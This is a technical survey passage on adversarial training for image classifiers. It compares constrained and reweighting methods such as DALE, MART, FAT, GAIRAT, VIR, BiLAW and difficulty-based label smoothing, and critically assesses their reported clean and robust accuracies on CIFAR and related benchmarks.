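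The Pareto front of deep networks can be free of dents even though their losses are non-convex. Suppose that for any two networks, a third can reproduce the average of their predicted probabilities. Cross-entropy is convex in the probabilities, so the third network's clean loss is at most the average of the other two clean losses. The same holds for the adversarial loss, because a single perturbation can't raise the two networks' average loss above what separate worst-case perturbations would. The front would then have no dents, and some fixed $\lambda$ could reach each point on it, although several points might share the same $\lambda$.

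Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, prove that if the network can approximate such averages, capping the clean loss is nearly equivalent to minimising a suitable combination of the two losses. A large network may come close to satisfying this assumption, but a ResNet-18 may be too small to approximate the average of two other ResNet-18s. The proof also concerns the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find. An adaptive rule could therefore still help, but mostly by helping gradient descent find better weights rather than by reaching trade-offs that no fixed $\lambda$ can describe.

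### Training with a cap on the clean loss

Robey and colleagues put the desired clean performance directly into the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\; L_a(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_c(\theta)\le\rho$$

This asks for the most robust network among those with a clean loss of at most $\rho$. Their method, DALE, gives the clean loss a multiplier $\nu$, which starts at zero, and alternates between two updates:

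$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g_a+\nu\,g_c),\qquad \nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+\eta_d\,(L_c-\rho)\big)$$

where $\eta_d$ is the learning rate for the multiplier. The multiplier rises while the clean loss is above the cap and falls when it is below. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, the network missed the cap at first, so the multiplier grew. After several epochs the clean loss fell below the cap, and the multiplier shrank again, leaving more weight on the adversarial loss.

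The first update has the same form as CA-AT's $g_a + k\,g_c$, but the two methods set the coefficient differently. CA-AT recomputes $k$ in each batch from the angle between the gradients, even if the clean loss is already low. DALE changes $\nu$ gradually according to how far the network is from a stated goal.

The next table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the last three rows, Robey and colleagues kept the multiplier fixed throughout training.

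| Training | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.5$ | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, $\rho = 0.8$ | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, $\rho = 1.0$ | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed $\nu = 0.1$ | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed $\nu = 0.5$ | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed $\nu = 1.0$ | 84.5 | 45.8 |

The cap controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Loosening it from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raises PGD-20 accuracy by 3.3 points. DALE at $\rho = 0.8$ beats PGD-AT and TRADES on both measures, but the comparison includes only PGD results, not AutoAttack.

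DALE also changes the training attack by adding random noise to each PGD step, so its lead over PGD-AT may not come from the constraint. The fixed-multiplier rows separate the two changes, because they use the new attack without the multiplier update. These rows don't establish Robey and colleagues' conclusion that DALE's robustness relies on updating the multiplier during training. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 beats DALE at $\rho = 0.5$ on both clean accuracy and robustness. Compared with DALE at $\rho = 0.8$, it has 1.4 points more clean accuracy and 0.6 points less robustness.

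The sweep also stopped too early. Robustness was still rising as the multiplier fell to 0.1, the smallest value tested, so values between 0 and 0.1 might have matched DALE's more robust settings. A multiplier of 0.1 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.91$, and 1.0 to $\lambda = 0.5$.

The stronger argument for a cap is convenience. A coefficient such as $\lambda$ doesn't specify the resulting clean performance, so finding the right value can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of 20 learning rates for the multiplier did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to training time.

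Constraints have practical problems too. In the example with $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, the simple alternating updates never converge, so Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the changes in the multiplier. They recommend constraints for firm requirements and accept that weighted losses may suit softer preferences. Clean accuracy could be a firm requirement or a softer preference, depending on the application.

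Overfitting is a bigger concern for image classifiers. A cap on the training loss stops having an effect once the network fits the clean training images, which PGD-AT networks can do almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. The multiplier then falls to zero and the method becomes PGD-AT, even if the clean loss on new images is far above the cap. A simple remedy would be to update the multiplier using the clean loss on held-out images. The cap also limits the loss rather than the error rate, so a researcher who wants 85% clean accuracy still has to find the matching $\rho$.

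*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to large pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. It trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same output as the original encoder gave the clean one. The constraint limits how far the encoder's output for each clean image may move from the original encoder's output. The paper mainly compares LORE with FARE, which uses the same adversarial loss without the constraint.

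The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, an encoder that matches images with text, on ImageNet at a training budget of 4/255. LORE had 50.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.6% for FARE. Under two of AutoAttack's APGD attacks at a test budget of 2/255, LORE had 32.6% accuracy and FARE had 24.1%. For a small version of DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, LORE raised clean accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3% but lowered robustness at 2/255 from 51.2% to 50.0%.

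FARE has no separate clean term, so those figures don't show that a constraint beats a fixed weight. To compare the two, Khodabandeh and colleagues added a penalty with a fixed coefficient to FARE, varied the coefficient, and trained ten LORE models with different caps. LORE had higher robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy, which is better evidence for an adaptive multiplier than DALE's results. But part of LORE's advantage comes from weighting images differently. A small network gives each image its own multiplier, which worked significantly better than using one multiplier for all images.

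## Weighting examples by difficulty or distance to the boundary

CA-AT, ExGrad and DALE all combine batch-averaged gradients, which hide large differences between images. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements in which an ordinary network classified about 89% of CIFAR-10 cats and 96% of ships correctly. Under PGD, an adversarially trained network of the same kind classified only about 17% of the cats and 59% of the ships correctly.

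Some methods adjust training for each image separately, either by multiplying its loss by a weight or by changing the strength of the attack on it. Their inventors disagree about whether hard images should get more attention or less.

### Extra regularisation for misclassified images

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, puts extra pressure on images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, based it on an experiment with an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10. After PGD-AT, the network still misclassified 13% of its clean training images. The researchers set these aside, along with an equally large group of correctly classified images. They then retrained the network several times, treating one of the groups differently each time:

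- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered test robustness drastically. Leaving the correctly classified group unperturbed lowered it only slightly.
- Replacing PGD with FGSM barely mattered for the misclassified images, but it reduced robustness when applied to the correctly classified group.
- Adding the KL penalty from TRADES to the loss raised robustness for both groups, and more for the misclassified one.

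They concluded that for misclassified images the choice of loss matters much more than the strength of the attack. The MART loss for one image is

$$-\ln p_y(x+\delta)\;-\;\ln\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x+\delta)\Big)\;+\;\beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the perturbed image, and the second grows when any wrong class becomes too likely. The third is the TRADES penalty multiplied by a weight, $1-p_y(x)$, which is near 0 for an image the network classifies confidently and correctly, and near 1 for one it gets badly wrong. Because the weight is part of the loss, the network can also reduce the penalty by becoming more accurate on the clean image.

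Wang and colleagues reported that a ResNet-18 trained with MART on CIFAR-10 reached 83.07% clean accuracy and 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 84.44% and 47.55% for PGD-AT. The weighting accounts for only part of the robustness gain, since robustness fell when they removed the weight but also fell substantially when they replaced the first two terms of the loss with plain cross-entropy. A later variant of TRADES, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness*, also regularises less robust images more strongly.

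### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) weakens the attack on images that are easy to attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argued in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) that ten PGD steps often push an image far across the decision boundary, into a region full of clean images from another class. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the hidden-layer outputs for perturbed images from the two classes overlapped heavily, which makes the classes hard to separate.

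FAT looks for the mildest perturbation that still fools the network by a margin $\rho$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\min_k L(\theta,x+\delta,k)\ge\rho$$

The algorithm runs PGD for up to $K$ steps and checks the prediction before each one. Once the prediction is wrong, the attack continues for at most $\tau$ more steps. Images that withstand the attack receive all $K$ steps, and setting $\tau = K$ gives PGD-AT. As the network becomes more robust, attacks take longer to succeed, so the training images become harder without a hand-set schedule. Stopping early also saves computation.

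The parameter $\tau$ controls the trade-off. With $\tau=0$, networks had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness. Beyond about $\tau=2$, clean accuracy kept falling while robustness levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues reported that a WRN-32-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with friendly adversarial training (FAT) reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20, compared with the 87.30% and 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD-AT. They concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy, but that conclusion relied on a weak baseline. Later reruns, led by the same researcher, compared the two methods at their best checkpoints, where PGD-AT reached 51.96% under PGD-20 and FAT 51.24%. Under PGD+, which makes five attempts of 40 steps each, PGD-AT reached 51.28% and FAT only 46.14%. In these reruns, FAT's clean accuracy was 2.2 points higher than PGD-AT's, and its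 accuracy under PGD+ was 5.1 points lower.

FAT does better with TRADES. On a WRN-34-10, it raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60%, while accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 56.61% to 55.98%. Accuracy under CW, an attack that maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, fell only from 54.47% to 54.29%.

### Counting the steps to the boundary

The FAT reruns come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), who introduced GAIRAT in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. GAIRAT gives large weights to images near the decision boundary and small weights to images far from it. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image. They also found that more and more training images withstand the attack as PGD-AT continues, and they blamed late overfitting on these safe images reducing the influence of the vulnerable ones.

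GAIRAT measures distance by $\kappa$, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly. The weight is

$$w=\tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\!\big(c+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the total number of steps, usually 10, and $c$ is a constant, for example −1. The program then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within the batch, and multiplies each image's adversarial loss by its weight. With these settings, the weight before rescaling drops from 0.88 at three steps to 0.50 at four and 0.12 at five. All weights stay equal for an initial period, because the boundary means little until the network has learned something.

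On a WRN-32-10, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that GAIRAT reached 57.81% accuracy under PGD-20 and 85.75% on clean images, compared with 51.96% and 86.92% for PGD-AT. Combining GAIRAT with FAT gave 56.21% under PGD-20 and 88.59% on clean images, both higher than PGD-AT.

### Three images under three methods

A made-up batch with two classes shows how differently the methods treat the same images. The network classifies image A confidently, image B correctly but by a small margin, and image C wrongly. The attack has ten steps, MART uses $\beta=5$, GAIRAT uses $c=-1$, and FAT uses $\tau=0$.

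| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability, clean | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Correct-class probability, after ten PGD steps | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Steps survived, $\kappa$ | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| MART weight, $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| MART weighted penalty | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| MART total loss | 0.47 | 3.98 | 6.55 |
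| GAIRAT weight, before rescaling | 0.000006 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GAIRAT weight, after rescaling | 0.00001 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| FAT attack steps used in training | 10 | 3 | 0 |

MART gives image C twice the weight of image B, but B has the larger penalty because the attack changes its prediction more. Image A has almost no penalty but still contributes through the first two terms of the loss. GAIRAT removes image A from training.

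FAT and GAIRAT use $\kappa$ in opposite ways. With $\tau=0$, FAT stops attacking an image after exactly $\kappa$ steps, so it uses the fewest steps on the images that GAIRAT weights most heavily.

### Why MART and FAT can both work

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, pointed out that MART focuses on examples that FAT tries to avoid. The MART and FAT papers nevertheless both reported improvements.

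When Ge and colleagues compared MART and FAT with TRADES on CIFAR-10, MART had higher robustness but lower clean accuracy, while FAT had higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. They attribute this to hard images mattering mainly for clean accuracy and easy ones mainly for robustness. Emphasizing robustness on hard images, as MART does, therefore lowers clean accuracy, and reducing that emphasis recovers some of it.

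The methods also change different parts of training: FAT changes the attack, and MART changes the loss. In the MART experiment by Wang and colleagues, using a weaker attack, FGSM, on misclassified images did almost no harm, but leaving those images unperturbed drastically lowered robustness. The FGSM result is compatible with FAT at $\tau=1$ or more, although the match is loose, since FGSM uses the full budget in one step and a single FAT step uses only a fraction of it. At $\tau=0$, FAT leaves misclassified images unperturbed, which may explain why its networks were least robust at that setting.

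FAT also weakens the attack on images like B, which the network classifies correctly before the attack. The MART experiment suggests that this reduces robustness. But the two methods can be combined, and Zhang and colleagues report that adding early stopping to MART improved its results.

### GAIRAT and MART under stronger attacks

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that one change to PGD removed GAIRAT's advantage. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with PGD, multiplying the network's logits by 10 before computing the attack's loss. Its accuracy was 43.89%, compared with the published 53.76% under PGD-20 at the last checkpoint. The same scaling made the attack weaker against PGD-AT and FAT. Adding more steps to ordinary PGD wouldn't have exposed the problem, because even 200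 small steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to subtle gradient masking caused by the reweighted loss. They don't explain in detail why larger scores help the attacker, but it may be because they concentrate the attack on the wrong class most likely to succeed. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. If the correct class scores 1.0 and two wrong classes score 0.8 and 0.5, the stronger wrong class gets 57% of the push. After the scores are multiplied by 10, it gets 95%. GAIRAT probably produces unusually close scores because it stops training on an image once the image is safe, so training does little to widen the gap.

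Two years later, Fakorede and colleagues tested several weighting methods, including their own, VIR, in one setup with four random seeds each. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MAIL replaces GAIRAT's step count with a continuous measure, the correct-class probability minus the highest wrong-class probability on the perturbed image.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
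|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.12 | 51.58 | 51.75 | 47.92 |
| TRADES | 83.56 | 52.07 | 52.26 | 48.32 |
| MART | 80.32 | 54.03 | 49.29 | 47.61 |
| GAIRAT | 83.33 | 54.91 | 40.95 | 32.89 |
| MAIL | 84.32 | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| VIR with PGD-AT | 84.59 | 56.42 | 52.18 | 48.21 |
| VIR with TRADES | 82.03 | 54.86 | 53.11 | 51.03 |

GAIRAT leads PGD-AT by 3.3 points under PGD but trails it by 15 under AutoAttack. Most of the drop from PGD to AutoAttack already appears under CW, which, like the scaled attack, directly targets the strongest wrong class. On a WRN-34-10, GAIRAT trails PGD-AT by 9.6 points under AutoAttack. Square Attack with 5,000 queries reduces the GAIRAT network's accuracy to 51.97%, below its 57.09% under PGD-100, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Against PGD-AT, Square Attack is weaker than PGD-100.

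Gradient masking explains why PGD overestimates GAIRAT's robustness, but not why its true robustness is lower than PGD-AT's. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT gives too little weight to the less vulnerable images, so the network becomes less robust on them. Their tests of VIR support this. When they weighted the PGD-AT loss only by how uncertain the network was about the clean image, accuracy rose by 2.9 points under PGD-100 and fell by 2.4 under AutoAttack. GAIRAT's accuracy changes in the same directions, but by more.

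Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to do so. But PGD-AT also trains only on PGD, and its accuracy is less than 4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. GAIRAT's weakness may depend on the training data. Hitaj and colleagues mention that the original GAIRAT model had 59% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with additional pseudo-labelled images.

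MART does much better under AutoAttack, but its gain also disappears on CIFAR-10, where its AutoAttack accuracy is about the same as PGD-AT's and its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower. On TinyImageNet, which has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet, it gains 1.2 points under AutoAttack and loses 2.9 on clean images.

VIR avoids neglecting safe images by setting a minimum weight, $b$:

$$w=a\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)+b$$

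VIR gives the most weight to images that are already hard for the network to classify and whose predictions the attack changes a lot. Adding VIR to PGD-AT raises accuracy by 4.8 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack, which is within the variation between seeds.

With TRADES, VIR gains 2.7 points under AutoAttack, but it also used a larger TRADES coefficient than the ResNet-18 baseline. The baseline's coefficient was 4. VIR's was 5, and from epoch 76 VIR multiplied it by a weight of at least 1.6, so every image had a coefficient of 8 or more. In the reruns by Ye and colleagues, raising the coefficient from 3 to 9 alone added 2.4 points under AutoAttack and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. VIR with TRADES lost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy, so weighting may still help, but probably by less than 2.7 points.

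### Learning the weights from validation images

MART, GAIRAT and VIR all use formulas that their inventors chose by hand. BiLAW, from Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, learns the formula during training. Its input is a list of margins, one for each class $j$:

$$\Delta_j=p_y(x)-p_j(x)$$

A negative entry means the network scores class $j$ above the correct one. The full list of margins contains more information than the smallest alone, and Holtz and colleagues found that attacks often push an image into a class other than the one with the smallest margin. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units turns the margins into a weight.

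The weighting network learns from 1,000 images held out of the training set. Each update has three steps:

1. The program takes a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights on the adversarial losses.
2. It measures the adversarial loss of the trial classifier on held-out images, and adjusts the weighting network to lower that loss.
3. It returns to the original classifier and takes the real step with the new weights.

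The second step depends on how one image's weight affects the held-out loss. Let $g_j$ be the adversarial gradient of training image $j$ and $g_{\text{val}}$ the average adversarial gradient on the held-out images, measured after the trial step. The trial step is $\tilde\theta=\theta-\eta\sum_j w_j g_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\tilde\theta)}{\partial w_j}=-\eta\; g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_j$$

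Raising the weight of image $j$ lowers the held-out loss when the inner product is positive. This is the usual test for gradient conflict, but it is applied to one image at a time and compares two adversarial gradients instead of a clean and an adversarial one. Holtz and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that has no weighting network and makes each weight proportional to this inner product.

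The next table gives their results for a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| GAIRAT | 84.7 | 56.8 | 43.4 |
| Weights from gradient agreement | 86.6 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

The simpler variant beats PGD-AT slightly under PGD but loses to it by 5.1 points under AutoAttack. The held-out loss comes from PGD, so the weights favour images that help against PGD. That can't be the whole explanation, because BiLAW learns from the same held-out loss and gains 3.4 points under AutoAttack. Noise is probably another cause, since an inner product between one image's gradient and a small batch average varies a lot from step to step, whereas the weighting network has to give similar weights to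 images with similar margins.

The AutoAttack figures come from only 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. When BiLAW uses the TRADES loss, its 1.5-point lead over TRADES on AutoAttack could therefore be chance, but its 4-point lead in clean accuracy is more convincing.

The CIFAR-100 results are the best evidence for learned weights. TRADES had 56.5% clean and 26.9% AutoAttack accuracy with a coefficient of 6, and 62.4% and 22.2% with a coefficient of 1. BiLAW with TRADES had 62.8% and 27.2%, matching the better TRADES result on both measures. Testing more closely spaced coefficients and repeating the runs would make this evidence much stronger.

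Holtz and colleagues also gave an attacker access to the weighting network, and the attack became slightly weaker. This result is reassuring but unsurprising, because the classifier doesn't use the weights to make predictions.

### A separate budget for every image

Training can give each image its own perturbation budget instead of stopping an attack early. *MMA Training* argued in 2018 that one budget for all images is probably suboptimal because some images are naturally closer to being ambiguous than others.

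In the supplement to *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to fast adversarial training, which perturbs images with a single gradient step. Their method, DDG, gives larger budgets to images that the network classifies confidently and smaller budgets to the others. They compared several ways of assigning the budgets for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, testing each at 8/255.

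| Budget rule | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh function of confidence (default) | 82.7 | 59.6 | 48.1 |
| Percentile of confidence | 82.8 | 59.6 | 48.1 |
| Linear, from 4/255 to 12/255 | 84.8 | 57.5 | 47.4 |
| Random, range over three runs | 68.5–70.2 | 46.5–47.7 | 40.9–41.7 |

The random rule used the same set of budgets but ignored confidence. All three random runs suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that one-step training is prone to. Matching budgets to confidence therefore keeps training stable, while the exact formula matters little. Because the random runs failed, they don't show how much matching improves accuracy when training is stable.

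DDG combines the two approaches that Ge and colleagues found contradictory. It uses weaker attacks on uncertain images, as FAT does, and adds regularisation for misclassified ones, as MART does. Strengthening the regularisation raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy until training becomes unstable. As the attack budgets vary more widely, clean accuracy keeps rising, but robustness peaks and then declines. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to attacks on uncertain images becoming too weak.

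The PGD figure again overstates the gain. DDG's 59.3% under PGD-100 is nearly 8 points above the ResNet-18 that Fakorede and colleagues trained with PGD-AT, but its AutoAttack accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. The training recipes differ, but DDG's lead over TDAT, an earlier one-step method, also shrinks or disappears under AutoAttack. On a ResNet-34, DDG leads TDAT by 4.0 points under PGD-20 and 1.0 under AutoAttack. On VGG-11, an older network, it leads by 4.4 points under PGD-20 but trails by 0.8 under AutoAttack.

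Zhao and colleagues call the AutoAttack gains marginal. They explain that targeted APGD needs only one wrong class to succeed, and that any fast method will struggle to suppress all the wrong classes at once. Speed is a better argument for DDG. Training took 36 minutes, compared with 120 for MART on the same graphics card, and the resulting network was about as robust under AutoAttack as those Fakorede's group trained with ten-step attacks.

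## Finding examples that help one accuracy and harm the other

Xue and colleagues suspect that some training images cause serious gradient conflict while others cause none, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a training program could treat the few images that cause serious conflict differently instead of altering the gradient of every batch. The evidence so far comes mostly from experiments that remove or reweight a group of images and then compare clean and robust accuracy. Such experiments can identify conflicting examples, meaning images that raise one accuracy and lower the other when the model is trained on them, but they don't measure gradients.

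### Atypical images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied images that a network can classify correctly only by memorising them. They used an existing measure of memorisation, which compares networks trained with and without the image $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i)=\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid x_i\text{ in training set}]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x_i\mid x_i\text{ left out}]$$

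They call an image atypical if this value exceeds 0.15 and typical if it is below 0.02. Atypical images make up about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training set but only a little over 10% of CIFAR-10.

A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 eventually fitted almost all the atypical training images and about 80% of their perturbed versions. On test images similar to these atypical images, clean accuracy rose to nearly 40%, but accuracy under PGD attack stayed at about 10% throughout training. Memorising atypical images therefore helped the network recognise similar clean images but did not make it robust on them.

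The researchers then trained networks on all the typical images plus 0%, 20% or 100% of the atypical ones. On typical test images, the network trained without atypical images had 92% clean accuracy and 52% accuracy under PGD. Including all the atypical images lowered these figures to 85% and 44%. Atypical images did not reduce accuracy in this way in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images resemble another class. For example, a network that memorises a plate that looks like an apple may then mistake apples for plates.

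Their method, benign adversarial training (BAT), reduces the influence of such images. It gives each perturbed image a poisoning score, the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class:

$$q=\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x+\delta)$$

If an image is atypical and the network misclassifies its perturbed version, BAT multiplies its loss by $e^{-\alpha q}$, while all other images keep a weight of 1. An atypical plate that the network calls an apple with probability $q=0.8$ gets a weight of 0.45 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.20 when $\alpha=2$. Xu and colleagues describe the weights of high-scoring images as close to zero, but no weight can fall below 0.37 when $\alpha=1$ or 0.14 when $\alpha=2$. BAT also adds a loss that pulls together the hidden-layer outputs of typical images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes.

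The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last two columns are clean accuracies on the typical and atypical test images.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, most robust checkpoint | 56.9 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 90.6 | 29.5 |
| PGD-AT, most accurate checkpoint | 57.8 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 88.3 | 40.1 |
| TRADES | 56.6 | 26.9 | 23.9 | 88.9 | 37.3 |
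| BAT, $\alpha=1$ | 59.5 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 92.3 | 36.3 |
| BAT, $\alpha=2$ | 59.3 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 92.3 | 33.1 |

BAT mainly improves clean accuracy, beating the most robust PGD-AT checkpoint by 2.6 points. Its 0.7-point lead under AutoAttack is small for a comparison without repeated runs. On WRN-28-10, BAT leads PGD-AT by 2.3 points on both measures, but the paper lists identical figures for PGD-AT's most robust and most accurate checkpoints. Those figures may come from late in training, when robustness has usually declined.

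These results don't isolate the effect of the poisoning score, because the extra loss also contributed. Xu and colleagues varied both settings and found that each part helped, but that too much of either reduced clean accuracy.

### Removing the hardest images

Xu and colleagues reported the effect of removing training images only on typical test images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the training images by how often a network misclassified the clean version during training, then trained a WRN-28-10 without either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest. They measured robust accuracy as accuracy under A³, a strong adaptive attack, at a budget of 8/255.

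| Training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

The clearest evidence for conflicting examples comes from grouping images by difficulty. The hardest group raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.6. The easiest group raises robust accuracy by 2.1 points and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged.

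The hard images also seem to contain few features that a robust network can use. An ordinary network scored 77.60% on clean test images when trained only on the 10,000 hardest images, and 78.46% when trained only on the 10,000 easiest. With PGD-AT, the hard images gave only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for the easy ones. When Lee and colleagues assigned random labels to the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set, clean accuracy fell but robust accuracy barely changed.

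Whether an image helps one accuracy and harms the other depends on the perturbation budget. In another set of PGD-AT runs, Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images partway through training. At 8/255 and 4/255, this lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 points. At 2/255, it lowered clean accuracy from 94.17% to 92.95% and robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%. A fixed list of harmful images would therefore not suit every budget.

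Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but their assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. In their model, hard examples have only non-robust features and a memorisation feature that works during training but fails on new data. They conclude that adding hard examples makes a linear classifier less accurate on normal ones. But in their formula, this happens only if the classifier has a non-zero bias. With two symmetric classes, the best bias is zero, so the number of hard examples has no effect on accuracy.

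Their practical remedy keeps the hard images but makes their labels less certain. Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 to

$$1-(1-\lambda_s)\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the image's difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\lambda_s$ is the target for the hardest image. The remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes. On CIFAR-10, DPLS raised PGD-AT's robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, and clean accuracy was almost the same, at 87.13%. Giving every image the same smoothing, with the same average strength, raised robust accuracy only to 51.99%.

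The harm therefore comes less from the hard images themselves than from fitting their labels too closely. On SVHN, DPLS raised accuracy by 23.7 points under PGD but by only 6.8 under A³, which suggests that smoothing can also make PGD less effective. An earlier paper, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), also found that removing low-quality images reduced the trade-off.

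### Accuracy-crucial and robustness-crucial images

Ge and colleagues rank images by robustness confidence, a running average of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after an attack:

$$c_i^t=a\,c_i^{t-1}+(1-a)\,p_y(x_i+\delta_i)$$

Here $t$ is the epoch and $a$ sets how slowly the average changes. Ge and colleagues call images with low values accuracy-crucial and images with high values robustness-crucial. In their experiments, each group was 30% of the training set. The names describe their conclusions about the groups, not how they selected them.

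They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. They kept both groups in the training data and changed the weights of the two TRADES loss terms for one group at a time, starting at epoch 50, when the learning rate dropped.

- Raising the clean-loss weight from 1 to 1.5 on accuracy-crucial images improved clean test accuracy significantly, but robustness then declined as training continued. Lowering the weight to 0.5 had the opposite effects.
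- The same changes on robustness-crucial images made little difference, probably because the network already classified them well.
- Weakening the robustness term gained more clean accuracy for each point of lost robustness when applied to accuracy-crucial images.
- Strengthening the robustness term gained more robustness for each point of lost clean accuracy when applied to robustness-crucial images.

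The first result is consistent with Lee and colleagues' removal experiment. Learning the labels of difficult images improves clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

Ge and colleagues therefore give each image its own TRADES coefficient, which rises in equal steps from the least robust image to the most robust. With a range of 4 to 12, the least robust image gets 4, the middle one 8 and the most robust 12. The next table compares this method with a fixed coefficient of 6, using means over three seeds.

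| Dataset | Coefficient | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 81.12 | 48.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 to 12 | 82.09 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 54.73 | 23.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 to 8 | 55.51 | 23.42 |
| TinyImageNet | 6 | 51.35 | 19.12 |
| TinyImageNet | 4 to 9 | 51.40 | 20.58 |

Both accuracies improve on all three datasets, though most of the gains are below one point. The average coefficient is higher than 6 in each case. A higher fixed coefficient would normally reduce clean accuracy, so the improvements probably come from how the method distributes the coefficients.

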